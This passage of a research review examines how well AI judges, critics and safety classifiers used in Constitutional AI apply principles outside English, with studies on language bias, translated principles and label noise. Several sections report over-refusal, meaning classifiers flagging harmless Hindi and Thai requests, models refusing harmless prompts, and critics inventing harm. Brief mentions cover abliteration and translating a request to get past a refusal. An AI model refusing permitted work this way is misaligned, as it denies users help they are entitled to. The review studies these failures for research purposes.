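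Most of the seven judges favoured English when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, their preferences varied. Aya Expanse almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus, a model trained to judge in many languages, almost always favoured the language of the question. These results are evidence of bias, but not of a bias that all judges share.

When both answers were in the same language, the judges did best in European languages and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the judges were close to guessing. This result shows that the judges made more errors in the African languages, but it does not show a bias.

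The study also examines whether judges favour English only because they find it more predictable. For M-Prometheus, the correlation between its preference and the difference in predictability was only −0.3 to −0.4 between English and Chinese. Adding the language to a statistical model improved its predictions, most of all for low-resource languages such as Yoruba, so predictability does not seem to be the whole cause. But the predictability measure is noisy, partly because GPT-4.1 rewrote the answers to fit each judge's style, and noise can make language look more important than it is.

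*Does the Judge Prefer English?* reports a different result for Chinese. Four judges compared 419 good English answers with Chinese translations of the same answers, in both orders, and called a tie in 82 to 98 percent of cases. When they chose a winner, all four picked the Chinese version more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the strongest preference, choosing Chinese in 15.0 percent of cases and English in 2.6 percent.

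The same judges were still less accurate in Chinese. When the researchers translated whole pairs, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 77.9 to 71.7 percent, and 14.1 percent of its verdicts changed between right and wrong, so about 10 percent went from right to wrong and 4 percent from wrong to right. A preference for English can't explain the added errors, because both responses in each pair were in Chinese.

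The two studies may be compatible. A judge may rate equally good answers as tied but choose by language when it cannot determine which of two different answers is right. Allowing ties, which the basic Constitutional AI procedure does not do, can also hide a weak preference.

A judge's preference for English can affect preference labels only if the two answers are in different languages, which could happen if an assistant sometimes replies to a Hausa prompt in English. The judge might then reward the assistant for using a language the user did not choose.

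### Length and the judge's own writing

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* describes findings that judges working in English tend to favour longer answers and their own text. There is much less evidence on whether these biases are stronger in other languages.

Zhang and colleagues tested their conventionally trained judge for preferences for longer answers and for its own writing. The rank correlation between an answer's length and its rating was 0.553, but this doesn't prove a bias, because longer answers may have been better. In comparisons involving the judge's own writing, 31.4 percent of its consistent verdicts favoured that writing. As with translationese, a share below 50 percent could also result from random mistakes. Zhang and colleagues did not break down either figure by language.

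A judge that understands little of a Hausa answer might rely more on its length. Researchers could test this hypothesis on Watts and colleagues' comparisons by checking whether the judge made more mistakes when the better answer was the shorter one, and whether the difference varied by language.

A judge's preference for its own writing matters less in Constitutional AI, because the same model writes both answers in a pair. But if this is really a preference for predictable text, the judge could still favour the more conventional answer.

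## Applying the same principle in another language

Most of the judges described so far decided whether an answer was correct, or which of two answers was better overall. A judge in Constitutional AI must apply a written principle, such as a rule against demeaning people for their ethnicity. Premise 2 is that judges are weaker outside English at this task too. Exam questions can't show whether this is true, because a judge must also understand the principle and know enough about local life to notice when it applies.

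### Three ways to reach the wrong verdict

The judge may misread the answer. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese word 屌, a vulgar term for the penis that people use both as a swear word and to praise someone with remarkable talent. If a user asks for a comment on a friend's guitar video and the assistant uses the word as praise, a judge that treats the word only as a swear word would mark the answer as abusive.

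A principle may change meaning when it is translated. Suppose a developer translates "choose the more respectful answer" into Swahili and uses *heshima* for "respect". The word can also mean honour or proper deference. A user writes that his father wants to treat malaria with herbs alone. One answer politely explains that the father is mistaken and recommends a clinic, while the other avoids contradicting him. The English principle allows polite disagreement, but a judge reading the Swahili version might choose the deferential answer.

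Wording can affect verdicts even within English. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 185 guidelines as instructions for a judge. The researchers found that 88.5 percent of the rewrites matched the originals, so about 21 needed correction. One instruction was to choose the response that "seems like a friend", but the original guideline was that the assistant should seem like one.

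The researchers then had Llama 3 8B apply all 185 principles to 1,800 conversations. Positive wording, such as "most reliable", matched people's preferences better than negative wording, such as "least unreliable". A translator who has to replace a positive word with a negated one could change a judge's choices while keeping the literal meaning. This is a guess, because Kyrychenko and colleagues did not compare languages.

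Finally, the judge may interpret both texts correctly but lack the local knowledge to connect them. Yong and colleagues report that people in South-East Asia use "banana" (yellow outside, white inside) to disparage people of Asian descent whom they see as having given up their culture for a Western one. Suppose an answer suggests "Banana" as a funny nickname for a cousin who has come home from studying in London. A judge could translate every word and interpret the rule against ethnic insults correctly, but still miss the insult because it takes "banana" to mean only the fruit.

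Caste raises the same difficulty. *AMBEDKAR* (Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues, 2025) uses Articles 14 to 17 of the Indian Constitution, which concern equality and non-discrimination, to reduce bias in language models. Its list of castes and communities has 136 entries, including Iyer and Jatav. If an answer advises a landlord to prefer tenants called Iyer to tenants called Jatav, a judge has to know that these names indicate caste to recognize the breach of equality.

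Models have some of this knowledge. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues removed the names of castes and religions from Indian news passages and asked models to fill the gaps. In their example, a model reads about a community protesting against the loss of job quotas and correctly supplies "Dalit". They count such correct guesses as a sign of bias, but a judge needs the same associations to recognise an insult about caste. They also tested Hindi, using machine translations of English-language news. Eight bilingual annotators rated the translations for accuracy. Passages originally written in Hindi might contain hints about caste that these translations lack.

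Researchers could find out which failure has occurred by changing one thing at a time:

| Failure | Example | Change to test |
|---|---|---|
| The judge misreads the answer | It takes praise for swearing | Add a correct paraphrase of the answer |
| The translated principle has a different meaning | "Respect" becomes deference | Use a second, checked translation of the principle |
| The judge lacks local knowledge | It takes "banana" for a fruit | Add a note on what the word means locally |

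If one change corrects the verdict, that change suggests the cause. The paraphrase must not explain the local meaning, because it would then correct a lack of knowledge as well as a misreading.

### When the principle names a non-Western reader

Anthropic's published principles include an instruction to consider people of a non-Western background. This instruction may make the judge check for offence it would otherwise miss, but it doesn't supply the knowledge needed to recognise an insult such as "banana" if the judge hasn't already learned it.

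The judge might instead rely on a stereotype of what non-Western people dislike and reject harmless answers about beer or divorce. "Non-Western" also covers most of the world's population, including people who disagree with each other. A Dalit reader and a Brahmin reader may differ on whether a joke about caste is harmful, and the principle does not specify whose view counts. Articles 14 to 17 give a judge more guidance because they set out particular rights.

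This principle also specifies the reader's background, regardless of the language of the text. Many Indians write to assistants in English, and a question in Spanish may come from Madrid. If a judge rejects a Hindi answer because it would offend people in India, it should also reject an English translation that keeps the offensive meaning. Even someone who thinks verdicts should follow local meaning would consider different verdicts here a mistake.

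To test this, researchers could give a judge the same answers in English and Hindi, with and without the reference to non-Western people. If adding the reference made the judge reject more answers in Hindi but not in English, the judge would be treating the language as a sign of the reader's background. Readers from several non-Western countries could check whether the extra rejections were justified.

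Kyrychenko and colleagues included principles from Anthropic's constitution in their experiment but did not test them in different languages. They also cite earlier research in which a Claude model trained with Constitutional AI tended to favour Western views. That finding suggests the method doesn't guarantee cultural balance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of this principle.

### One safety policy in 17 languages

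There is more evidence on safety classifiers, which label text as safe or unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two small models that Astroware AI built to screen users' requests before they reach an assistant. The company wrote a constitution of 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories and used it to generate training examples. Unlike a feedback model, HaloGuard judges requests instead of answers and doesn't read the constitution when it gives a verdict. But its results show how well a model trained on one constitution applies it in different languages.

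The developers first saw two opposite failures. In early tests, the model missed a much larger share of harmful requests when they were translated than when they were in English. In one early design, they added translations of harmful requests to the training data but not translations of harmless ones. Every Chinese example was therefore harmful, and the model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with almost complete confidence.

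To remove this bias, the developers gave each harmful subcategory a harmless counterpart on the same topic, with much of the same vocabulary. For instance, a request for malware could be paired with a question about detecting malware. They translated both the harmful and harmless examples into 46 languages, so neither the script nor an alarming word was enough to predict the label.

The table shows the results for the two models, which have 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. "False alarms" are harmless requests that the model flagged, and "missed" are harmful requests that it let through.

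| Language group | False alarms, 0.8B | Missed, 0.8B | False alarms, 4B | Missed, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |

The developers present these as results on their own data, but the overall averages they report match those for the 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts, an outside test of mostly translated English requests. Hindi is the only Indic language in that test and Thai the only Southeast Asian one, so the last two rows probably describe one language each.

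The developers conclude that they have only partly removed the bias, because the false alarm rate in every group is well above the English rate of 4.3 percent. But that English rate comes from a different set of tests. In the table, the smaller model's false alarm rate is 22.1 percent for English and within a percentage point of that for Arabic script and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Non-Latin script alone therefore no longer seems to trigger false alarms, and the remaining problem is specific to Hindi and Thai.

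A stricter standard can't explain these two rows, because it would produce more false alarms but fewer missed harmful requests, and HaloGuard had more of both. The smaller model's balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50 percent, was about 89 percent in English and 63 percent in Hindi.

The cause is unclear. The developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples. These made up 28.7 percent of the Indic data and 30.1 percent of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 45.4 percent of the English data. But the European, Arabic-script and East Asian groups had even smaller shares, between 25.4 and 27.7 percent, and the model did well on them. A shortage would also be more likely to make a model miss harm than raise false alarms.

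The results support premise 2 for small classifiers in Hindi and Thai. They don't include any African languages, although the training data covers seven. Akinode and colleagues' study covers six African languages but not English.

The developers used a language model to check that each of their translated harmful requests kept its original intent, but the check failed almost completely in a pilot in Amharic, a language with less data. The model rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review and a separate check for refusals found to be accurate. The developers then switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. With only 30 translations, the pilot can't give a reliable error rate.

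### Whether detailed definitions help

If judges disagree because a principle is vague, a longer one might help. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested this at Cisco with definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. For each category, they compared a one-paragraph definition with a long document that sets out required elements, exclusions and worked examples. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long.

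Six models labelled real ChatGPT conversations using both kinds of definition. Agreement improved most on whether the user intended harassment. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 22.9 conversations per 1,000 with the paragraph and 0.4 with the long document. Other gains were much smaller. For hateful content, the same two models' disagreements fell from 4.1 to 2.2 per 1,000.

These figures measure agreement between models, which can all make the same mistake. They also provide little evidence about other languages, because Berlin and Swanda do not name the languages of the conversations or give separate results for them. Such omissions are common. Yong and colleagues found that 50.6 percent of the English-only safety papers in their survey never mentioned that the language was English.

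Fu and Liu, by contrast, found that detailed grading rules made GPT-4o slightly less consistent across languages. Both results can be true, because two models can agree more with each other while each still changes its verdicts between languages.

The smallest model's errors suggest why a long definition may help less in a language the judge knows poorly. GPT-5.4 Nano still disagreed with Opus 4.6 about harassing intent in 5.9 conversations per 1,000. Across all categories, Nano was the one that flagged the conversation in 93 percent of their disagreements. It reacted to harmful words and overlooked the exclusions, for example by treating fictional characters as real victims. A judge with weak Hausa might likewise recognise a violent word but miss the phrase that shows it belongs to a folk tale. Nobody has established that the two cases are alike, but HaloGuard's false alarms in Hindi and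 Thai fit the same pattern.

A long definition can also make up for missing local knowledge by listing "banana" and explaining when it is an insult, but only if its writers know the word or consult someone who does. In one of Berlin and Swanda's cases, a user asked for an article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian Genocide was grossly inflated. The definition of hate speech did not mention genocide denial, and only one of four human annotators flagged the request. That failure came from the principle, and a better judge would not have corrected it. Longer definitions also give translators more chances to change the meaning by accident.

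### Apertus and the Swiss AI Charter

Developers used a constitution, the Swiss AI Charter, to train Apertus, a Swiss model for many languages. According to the model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), the charter has 11 articles on subjects such as preventing harm, respectful communication and keeping people in control. The Swiss values behind it include neutrality, consensus-building and multilingualism.

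The charter judge scored answers to only 72,698 prompts, or 16 percent of the total. These were the prompts that Qwen3-32B had identified as controversial, meaning that their answers depend on a person's values, plus two sets that the developers added. A general-purpose reward model scored the answers to the other 380,537.

This sorting step can fail too. If the sorting model mistakes a question about a local dispute for a factual one, the charter is not applied. When the developers compared the model's output with 800 labels from volunteers at two Swiss universities, it matched 73 percent of the time. The volunteers agreed with each other in only 66 percent of pairwise comparisons.

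Qwen3-32B also served as the judge. It read the full charter, a question and an answer, then rated the answer from 1 to 9 without explaining its choice. The developers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigned it. If the model assigned a probability of 0.6 to a 7 and 0.4 to an 8, the answer would score 7.4. The judge then compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs, because pairwise verdicts had been slightly more accurate in tests.

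The reward in training was an answer's rank among other answers to the same prompt:

reward = share of the 10 reference answers that score no higher than this one

An answer that scores at least as high as 7 of the 10 gets a reward of 0.7. Because only the ranking affects the reward, Apertus has some protection against the inflated scores that Zhou and colleagues found in certain languages, but none if the judge is wrong about which answer fits the charter better.

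People checked the charter more thoroughly than they checked the judge. The developers asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article and used the replies of the 88 percent who passed an attention check. Among replies that were not neutral, agreement averaged 97.3 percent across the articles. It was lowest, at 92.6 percent, for the article on educating users without giving licensed professional advice. The residents did not see how the judge applied the articles.

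The developers used Qwen3-32B both as the judge and to create the test for it. They had the model make a good answer worse in several steps, then checked whether its scores followed the same order. It might have ranked the answers correctly by their general quality, without considering the charter.

The technical report prints the survey question and the judge's instructions in English and does not break down the judge's accuracy by language. Some of the controversial prompts came from PolygloToxicityPrompts, a multilingual collection, so the judge probably also scored answers in other languages. It is unknown whether the judge applied the charter as well in German or Romansh as in English. Swiss speakers of each language could check this directly by applying the charter to a sample of answers and comparing their verdicts with the judge's.

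### Should the verdict be the same everywhere?

On one view, when a judge's English and Vietnamese verdicts on an answer differ, at least one of them goes against what the people who wrote the principle intended. They wrote one rule, and users should not lose its protection by writing in another language. Differences also create a loophole, because someone whose harmful request fails in English can translate it and try again.

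HaloGuard's developers applied this view to their data by copying each English label to every translation. Similarly, Berlin and Swanda treat most disagreement between raters as a sign that the definition is incomplete, and they add a ruling to settle the case.

On the other view, a judge can be right to change its verdict when the words mean something different locally. A judge that gave the same verdict on "banana" everywhere might just be applying the English meaning. Yong and colleagues point out that content can be harmless in one culture and deeply offensive in another, and that machine translation often loses culture-specific harms. They propose that linguists, anthropologists and AI researchers write principles for particular cultures, and that native speakers check both the principles and the training data.

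Separating the rule from the facts resolves much of this dispute. A rule against ethnic insults can stay the same while the list of insults changes from place to place. "Banana" can be an ethnic insult in Singapore and a harmless nickname in Finland. Applying one rule everywhere should therefore produce different verdicts in these two cases.

Readers who understand an answer in the same way can still disagree about it because they judge it by different values. Suppose an assistant advises a newly married woman to refuse to live with her husband's parents. Some readers will find this sensible and others disrespectful, though both groups understand the advice. Only the people who drafted the principle can decide which standard of respect applies, and they need to write it down.

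Following local opinion can also make a judge prejudiced. Where many people accept caste discrimination, a judge that copied the majority would approve answers that conflict with Articles 14 to 17 of the Indian Constitution. Those articles are also Indian, so a judge can be adapted to India without adopting the majority's view.

### Evidence that would tell error from local meaning

Researchers would need panels of native readers who apply the same written principle to the same answers in each language. They could then compare the panels' verdicts with the judge's:

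| Judge's verdicts in two languages | Readers' verdicts in those languages | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Different | The same | The judge made an error in one language |
| Different | Different in the same way | The judge responded to a local difference |
| The same | Different | The judge missed a local difference |
| The same | The same, but opposite to the judge's | The judge made the same error in both languages |

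Suppose a judge's English and Vietnamese verdicts differ on 60 of 500 answers. The readers' verdicts differ on 25, and on 20 of these the judge's differ in the same way. The judge therefore changed its verdict correctly on 20 answers and wrongly on 40, and it missed 5 local differences. A test of cross-lingual consistency would count all 60 changes as errors and fail to detect the 5 missed differences.

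Readers also disagree by chance, so each language needs two separate panels. If two Vietnamese panels differ from each other on 20 answers, a difference on 25 answers between the English and Vietnamese panels is weak evidence that Vietnamese readers understand the principle differently.

For the differences that remain, researchers could explain the local meaning to the principle's writers without revealing the verdicts. If the writers then agree that "banana" falls under their rule, the readers had applied the rule as intended. If the writers understand the answer as the readers do but still reject the readers' verdict, the two groups disagree about values.

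The test should also include requests that are harmful in any culture, such as asking how to trick a neighbour into revealing a PIN. A judge that changes its verdict on these as often as on insults probably has trouble reading the language.

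## Critiques and revisions outside English

Premise 2 covers critics as well as judges, but researchers have studied critiques mostly in English.

### What a good critique does

A good critique finds the fault in an answer, names it correctly, and leads to a revision that removes it without making the rest worse. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) similarly requires critiques of video captions to be accurate, complete and constructive, so the critic must also explain how to fix each error.

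Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 35 language models as critics in *CriticEval* and had people classify the models' mistakes. Most often, the critiques missed errors or lacked useful suggestions. Some critiques marked correct content as wrong, and some revisions did not follow the critique.

Removing a fault from an answer can make the rest of it less useful. When Bai and colleagues had a model revise its answers repeatedly, harmlessness scores rose with each revision, but helpfulness scores fell.

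### One Swahili answer and four ways to fail

A woman with small children asks in Swahili how to get rid of the rats in her kitchen. The model replies *Changanya sumu ya panya na unga wa mahindi, kisha uuache sakafuni usiku kucha* ("Mix rat poison with maize flour, then leave it on the floor overnight"). A good critique would point out that a child could eat the mixture, and would suggest traps or a locked bait box.

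| Failure | Critique | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Harm missed | "The advice is clear but gives no quantities" | Adds the quantities and leaves the poison on the floor |
| Harm invented | "The answer encourages killing" | Refuses to help with the rats |
| Poor revision | "A child could eat the poison" | Keeps the instructions and adds "be careful" |
| Language drift | "A child could eat the poison" | Recommends traps, but in English or in stiff, word-for-word Swahili |

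A critic might miss the harm because it does not understand *sakafuni* ("on the floor"), or flag harm that isn't there because it reacts to *sumu* ("poison") without following the rest of the sentence. The false alarms in *HaloGuard 1.0* suggest that the second mistake is more common in some languages than in others.

Models answering requests also refuse some harmless ones. For *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) wrote, in 60 languages, harmless requests worded like harmful ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8 percent of them. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, because native or fluent speakers who checked a sample in 11 languages agreed that the request was harmless only 65 percent of the time.

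Language drift in a revision is easy to overlook because the advice can still be safe. But the revision goes into the training data, so the assistant may learn to answer Swahili questions in English.

It is unclear how common such drift is. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) asked ten models questions in six languages and told them which language to answer in. In a hand-checked sample, only 61.4 percent of answers were in the requested language. The models followed requests for English least often, at 34.0 percent, so they were not simply falling back on English. In five-sixths of the sample, the question was in a different language from the one requested, and the models may often have answered in the language of the question. A developer who writes the critique and revision requests in Swahili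 would avoid this mismatch.

### Criticising and choosing are different skills

A judge that compares the rat-poison answer with one recommending traps can see from the second answer what a safer reply looks like. It could also choose correctly by guessing. A critic sees only one answer and has to notice the problem without that help.

Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, found a gap between these skills in English. They used a technique called abliteration to suppress the tendency to refuse in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 90 harmful requests, criticised its own answers and rewrote them.

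The two models built on Llama removed the most harm. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. Llama 3.1 usually failed at the revision step. It often identified the problem but kept the harmful content and added a warning, as in the third row of the table.

Yet the models that missed harm in their critiques could still recognise it in multiple-choice questions. After abliteration, Qwen almost always answered "no" when asked whether a situation was wrong, but it classified harmful situations correctly when given options. R1-Llama, a version of Llama trained to reason at length, was the best critic but scored lowest of the four models in six of the seven multiple-choice safety categories. A judge's accuracy at choosing between answers in Yoruba may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it critiques in Yoruba.

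Choosing between two answers can also be harder than critiquing one. If both answers suggest leaving poison on the floor, a judge has to decide which is worse, while a critic can point out the fault in either. On harmlessness, the models Lan and colleagues tested averaged 5.12 out of 10 for critiques of single answers and 3.97 for written comparisons of two. These results do not apply directly to the basic form of Constitutional AI, in which the feedback model compares answers without writing an explanation.

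### Whether the critique is needed

A developer can skip the critique and ask the model to revise its answer directly. Bai and colleagues compared English revisions made with and without critiques, scoring them with a model trained on people's judgments of harm. Critiques made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Bai and colleagues kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect and help the model find subtler harms.

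Better critiques lead to better revisions. Lan and colleagues had models revise answers with human-written critiques, with the models' own critiques, and without any critique.

| Critique | Average score on language tasks (out of 10) | Correct on mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 7.12 | 43.7% |
| The model's own | 5.48 | 13.0% |
| None | 5.16 | 14.4% |

The models' own critiques slightly improved results on language tasks, including harmlessness, and slightly worsened them on mathematics and code. Human critiques helped much more, which suggests that the models could often fix a fault once someone had pointed it out.

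*RefineBench* (2025) points to the same bottleneck. Llama 3.1 70B's pass rate stayed below 5 percent when it revised its answers four times without help, but reached 69.7 percent when it had guidance on what to fix. A full checklist of what a good answer needed also improved its results greatly. A detailed constitution might help a critic in the same way, if the critic understands both the constitution and the answer.

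*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) concludes that models are getting better at correcting their own mistakes, especially models trained to reason, although further rounds of correction bring smaller gains. Neither benchmark reports results by language, and Lan and colleagues leave other languages to future work.

### Multilingual Constitutional AI

One developer has tried the whole procedure in Arabic, English, Filipino, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish. Bevan (2024) describes the experiment in *Multilingual Constitutional AI*, a project page rather than a formal paper.

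Bevan started with about 7,000 harmful requests from the Aya red-teaming dataset, which *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) introduced. Each request has labels for the kinds of harm involved and for whether the harm is global (applying roughly everywhere) or local to a language or culture.

He then produced the training data in four steps:

1. He took Anthropic's 16 pairs of critique and revision requests and replaced the harms they mention with the labels of each prompt. One critique request became "Identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response contains" followed by the labelled harms.
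2. He translated these requests into the language of the prompt with NLLB-3.3B, a machine translation model. He did the same with the worked examples.
3. An abliterated version of Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, answered each prompt, criticised its answer and revised it.
4. He made a second dataset in the same way but without the critiques.

Bevan fine-tuned the base version of Mistral NeMo on 20,000 examples, of which 15 percent came from this safety data. The rest were general examples translated into the eight languages. He then ran direct preference optimization on 8,000 pairs in the same proportions, with the revision as the better answer in each safety pair. GPT-4o labelled the trained models' answers to 600 new prompts as harmful or harmless.

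| Model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Baseline, fine-tuned on general data only | 31% |
| Trained on critiqued revisions | 25% |
| Trained on direct revisions | 14% |
| Mistral's own safety-trained version | 25% |
| Abliterated version that wrote the data | 45% |

Bevan puts the reduction from direct revision at 50.3 percent. A fall from 31 to 14 percent is a reduction of about 55 percent, so he may have averaged the reductions in the eight languages. Some of the improvement may come from the preference training itself, since the baseline had only the supervised stage. The comparison between critiqued and direct revisions does not have this problem, because both models went through the same stages.

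Bevan's results by language appear only in a chart. He reports that his method reduced harm more than Mistral's safety training did in six of the eight languages. In Filipino, both Mistral's version and the model trained on critiqued revisions gave more harmful answers than the baseline, and only direct revision reduced harm. Local harms fell more than global ones. If the test prompts were split evenly, each language had about 75, so each language's percentage has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points. The Filipino result could also reflect mistakes by GPT-4o, since Bevan did not have native readers check its labels.

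The critiques seem to have made the training data worse. Revisions often began with remarks such as "Sure, here's the revised response:", and did so much more often when the model had written a critique first. Bevan could not explain why. A reviewer fluent in Hindi confirmed the problem in Hindi, but it appeared in all the languages, including English, so it is not evidence that critiques are worse outside English.

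Bevan notes that his result is the opposite of what Bai and colleagues found for small models. But they scored the revisions directly, while he tested models trained on the revisions. His requests also told the model which harm to remove, even without a critique, so a critique had less to add. The experiment hardly tests whether a critic can find a fault in Filipino or Hindi on its own, because the people who labelled the prompts had already done much of that work.

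The labels can also mislead the critic because they describe the request, and the model's answer was sometimes harmless. A critique request worded as if the harm is present may then lead the critic to describe harm that isn't there. A revision request to remove everything that "mentions" self-harm could remove advice on where to get help.

The project page lists helpfulness tests and a comparison with English-only training as future work. A model that refused every request would have scored a perfect 0 percent in Bevan's test, so the harm figures alone don't show whether users got a better assistant. None of his languages has as little data as Swahili or Yoruba.

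### Reasoning in English about another language

A critic can write in a different language from the answer. It could read the advice about rat poison in Swahili and work out in English what is wrong with it. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) compared models' reasoning in English with their reasoning in the language of the question, on school mathematics and difficult science questions.

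English reasoning usually led to more correct answers, and its advantage was larger in languages with fewer resources. But the models sometimes mistranslated the question and then solved the wrong problem. In mathematics, according to GPT-4o-mini's classification of the errors, mistranslation caused 77 percent of the wrong answers from English reasoning in low-resource languages and 30 percent in high-resource ones.

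The trade-off may be different for a critic. A mathematics problem usually keeps its meaning in a plain translation, but the harm in an answer may depend on a single word or a polite form of address. Saji and colleagues did not test open-ended questions. A critic that reasons in English could explain very well why rat poison is dangerous and still mistranslate the answer's instruction to the parent about where to put it.

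The language of the instruction matters less on average. Yeom and colleagues changed only that language and had each model estimate how likely its own answer was to be correct. They scored how well the estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. Switching the instruction's language changed the score by at most 0.02. Using the same language for the instruction and the answer raised it by 0.02 to 0.03 on two of the three tests.

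Individual verdicts could still change completely with the language of the instruction. One model gave a correct French answer a probability of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French, and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. The ten models were small (3 to 14 billion parameters) and had to reply with the English words "True" or "False" whatever the language of the instruction. All six languages have more data than Swahili.

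### When one model does every step

Self-critique may be especially vulnerable to a weak language because the same model writes the answer, the critique and the revision. Small losses at each step can add up, as in this invented example:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is harmful | 30% | 40% |
| Critic finds the harm | 80% | 60% |
| Revision then removes it | 90% | 80% |
| Answer is still harmful after revision | 8% | 21% |

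The last row is the share of first answers that are harmful multiplied by the chance that the harm survives. In Swahili, that is 0.40 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.80), or about 21 percent. If the critiques and revisions were as good as in English, only 11 percent of the Swahili answers would still be harmful.

This calculation assumes that the critic is equally likely to find every harm. But a model that recommends leaving poison on the floor because it misunderstood a Swahili word may misunderstand the same word when it criticises the answer. The critic would then miss the harms that the model is most likely to produce.

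Some evidence suggests that models revise better with another model's critique than with their own. In *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), models revised their own translations after receiving a critique. The average quality score fell from 83.46 to 82.13 after one round, and to 81.40 when the critique came from the translating model. With the best outside critic, the score fell only to 83.32, but the researchers picked that critic after seeing the results.

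The same experiment suggests that critique can help more where a model is weaker. Revision raised scores by 3.29 points for German into Chinese, a difficult direction, but lowered them by 5.01 for English into Spanish. A weak first translation has more errors to correct, so revision is less likely to spoil it. Swahili answers might therefore benefit more from revision than English ones, if the critic understands them. However, German, Chinese, English and Spanish all have plenty of data, and correcting a translation is a different task from removing harm.

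A model's first answer can be more or less safe outside English, depending on the model. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo 3.1 32B gave unsafe help with none of the original English requests but with 13.7 percent of the translated ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate fell from 13.0 percent in English to 5.3 percent in translation.

A model's answers in other languages can help correct its mistakes. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for reaching the same answer to a mathematics problem in several languages. Average performance across ten languages improved by 7.8 to 21.7 percent.

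Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, had more mixed results with questions about local culture. For each question, they identified the language in which Llama 3.1 8B answered more consistently, then had the model criticise its answer in the other language by comparing it with the more consistent one. After the model was trained on these critiques, its average score on questions in English rose from 53.6 to 58.9 percent. In the local languages, its score rose from 62.9 to 72.3 percent for Spain but fell from 24.6 to 21.3 percent in Hausa and from 16.6 to 13.4 percent in Assamese. Soegeng and colleagues attribute the losses to the tiny share of training data in these languages, so bad critiques may not be the cause.

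For critiques, premise 2 is plausible but largely untested. Fault-finding was the weak point in the English studies, and a critic that reads a language poorly should find fewer faults in text written in that language. But Bai and colleagues' revisions usually reduced harm even after a poor critique, and a model may need very little Swahili to replace a dangerous answer with a refusal. The risk is probably greater for faults that a refusal can't fix, such as one unsafe step in otherwise useful advice.

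Researchers could test whether the problem lies in the critiques or the revising by repeating Lan and colleagues' comparison in English and Swahili. A model would revise the same answers with a native reader's critique, with its own, and with none. If the Swahili revisions were good with the reader's critique but poor with the model's own, the problem would be the model's critiques. If they were poor with both, the problem would be its ability to revise. Native readers would also have to check that each revision still answers the question and is written in natural Swahili.

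## How wrong labels reach the trained model

Premise 3 is that training passes errors in the feedback on to the model instead of averaging them out. The mathematics of preference training supports this for biased labels. Random errors do average out, but they weaken the model's preference for better answers, so a language with more random errors in its labels benefits less from the same training.

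### Random errors

A reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula (Bradley and Terry, 1952) to predict which answer wins. If readers prefer Swahili answer B to answer A 90 percent of the time, the formula puts B's reward above A's by ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20.

Now suppose the feedback model reverses a share *f* of the labels at random. A label can favour B because readers prefer B and the label is right, or because readers prefer A and the label is wrong. If *p* is the readers' preference for B, then:

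preference for B in the labels = (1 − *f*) × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*) = *f* + (1 − 2*f*) × *p*

For *p* = 0.9, a reward model that fits the labels perfectly learns these differences:

| Labels reversed | Preference for B in the labels | Learned difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

B keeps the higher reward as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, but the smaller difference takes more labels to detect. When readers only slightly prefer one answer, a developer needs about 1 / (1 − 2*f*)² times as many labels to detect the preference with the same confidence. That is 1.6 times as many if 10 percent of labels are wrong, 6 times at 30 percent and 25 times at 40 percent. A low-resource language is likely to have both more errors and fewer labels.

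Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* that a developer who knows the error rate can undo the shrinkage. With 30 percent of labels reversed, their formula turns the learned difference of 0.66 back into 2.20. They build this correction into training, so the developer doesn't have to identify the wrong labels. But if 10 percent of the English labels and 30 percent of the Swahili labels were wrong, a single assumed rate could not be right for both languages.

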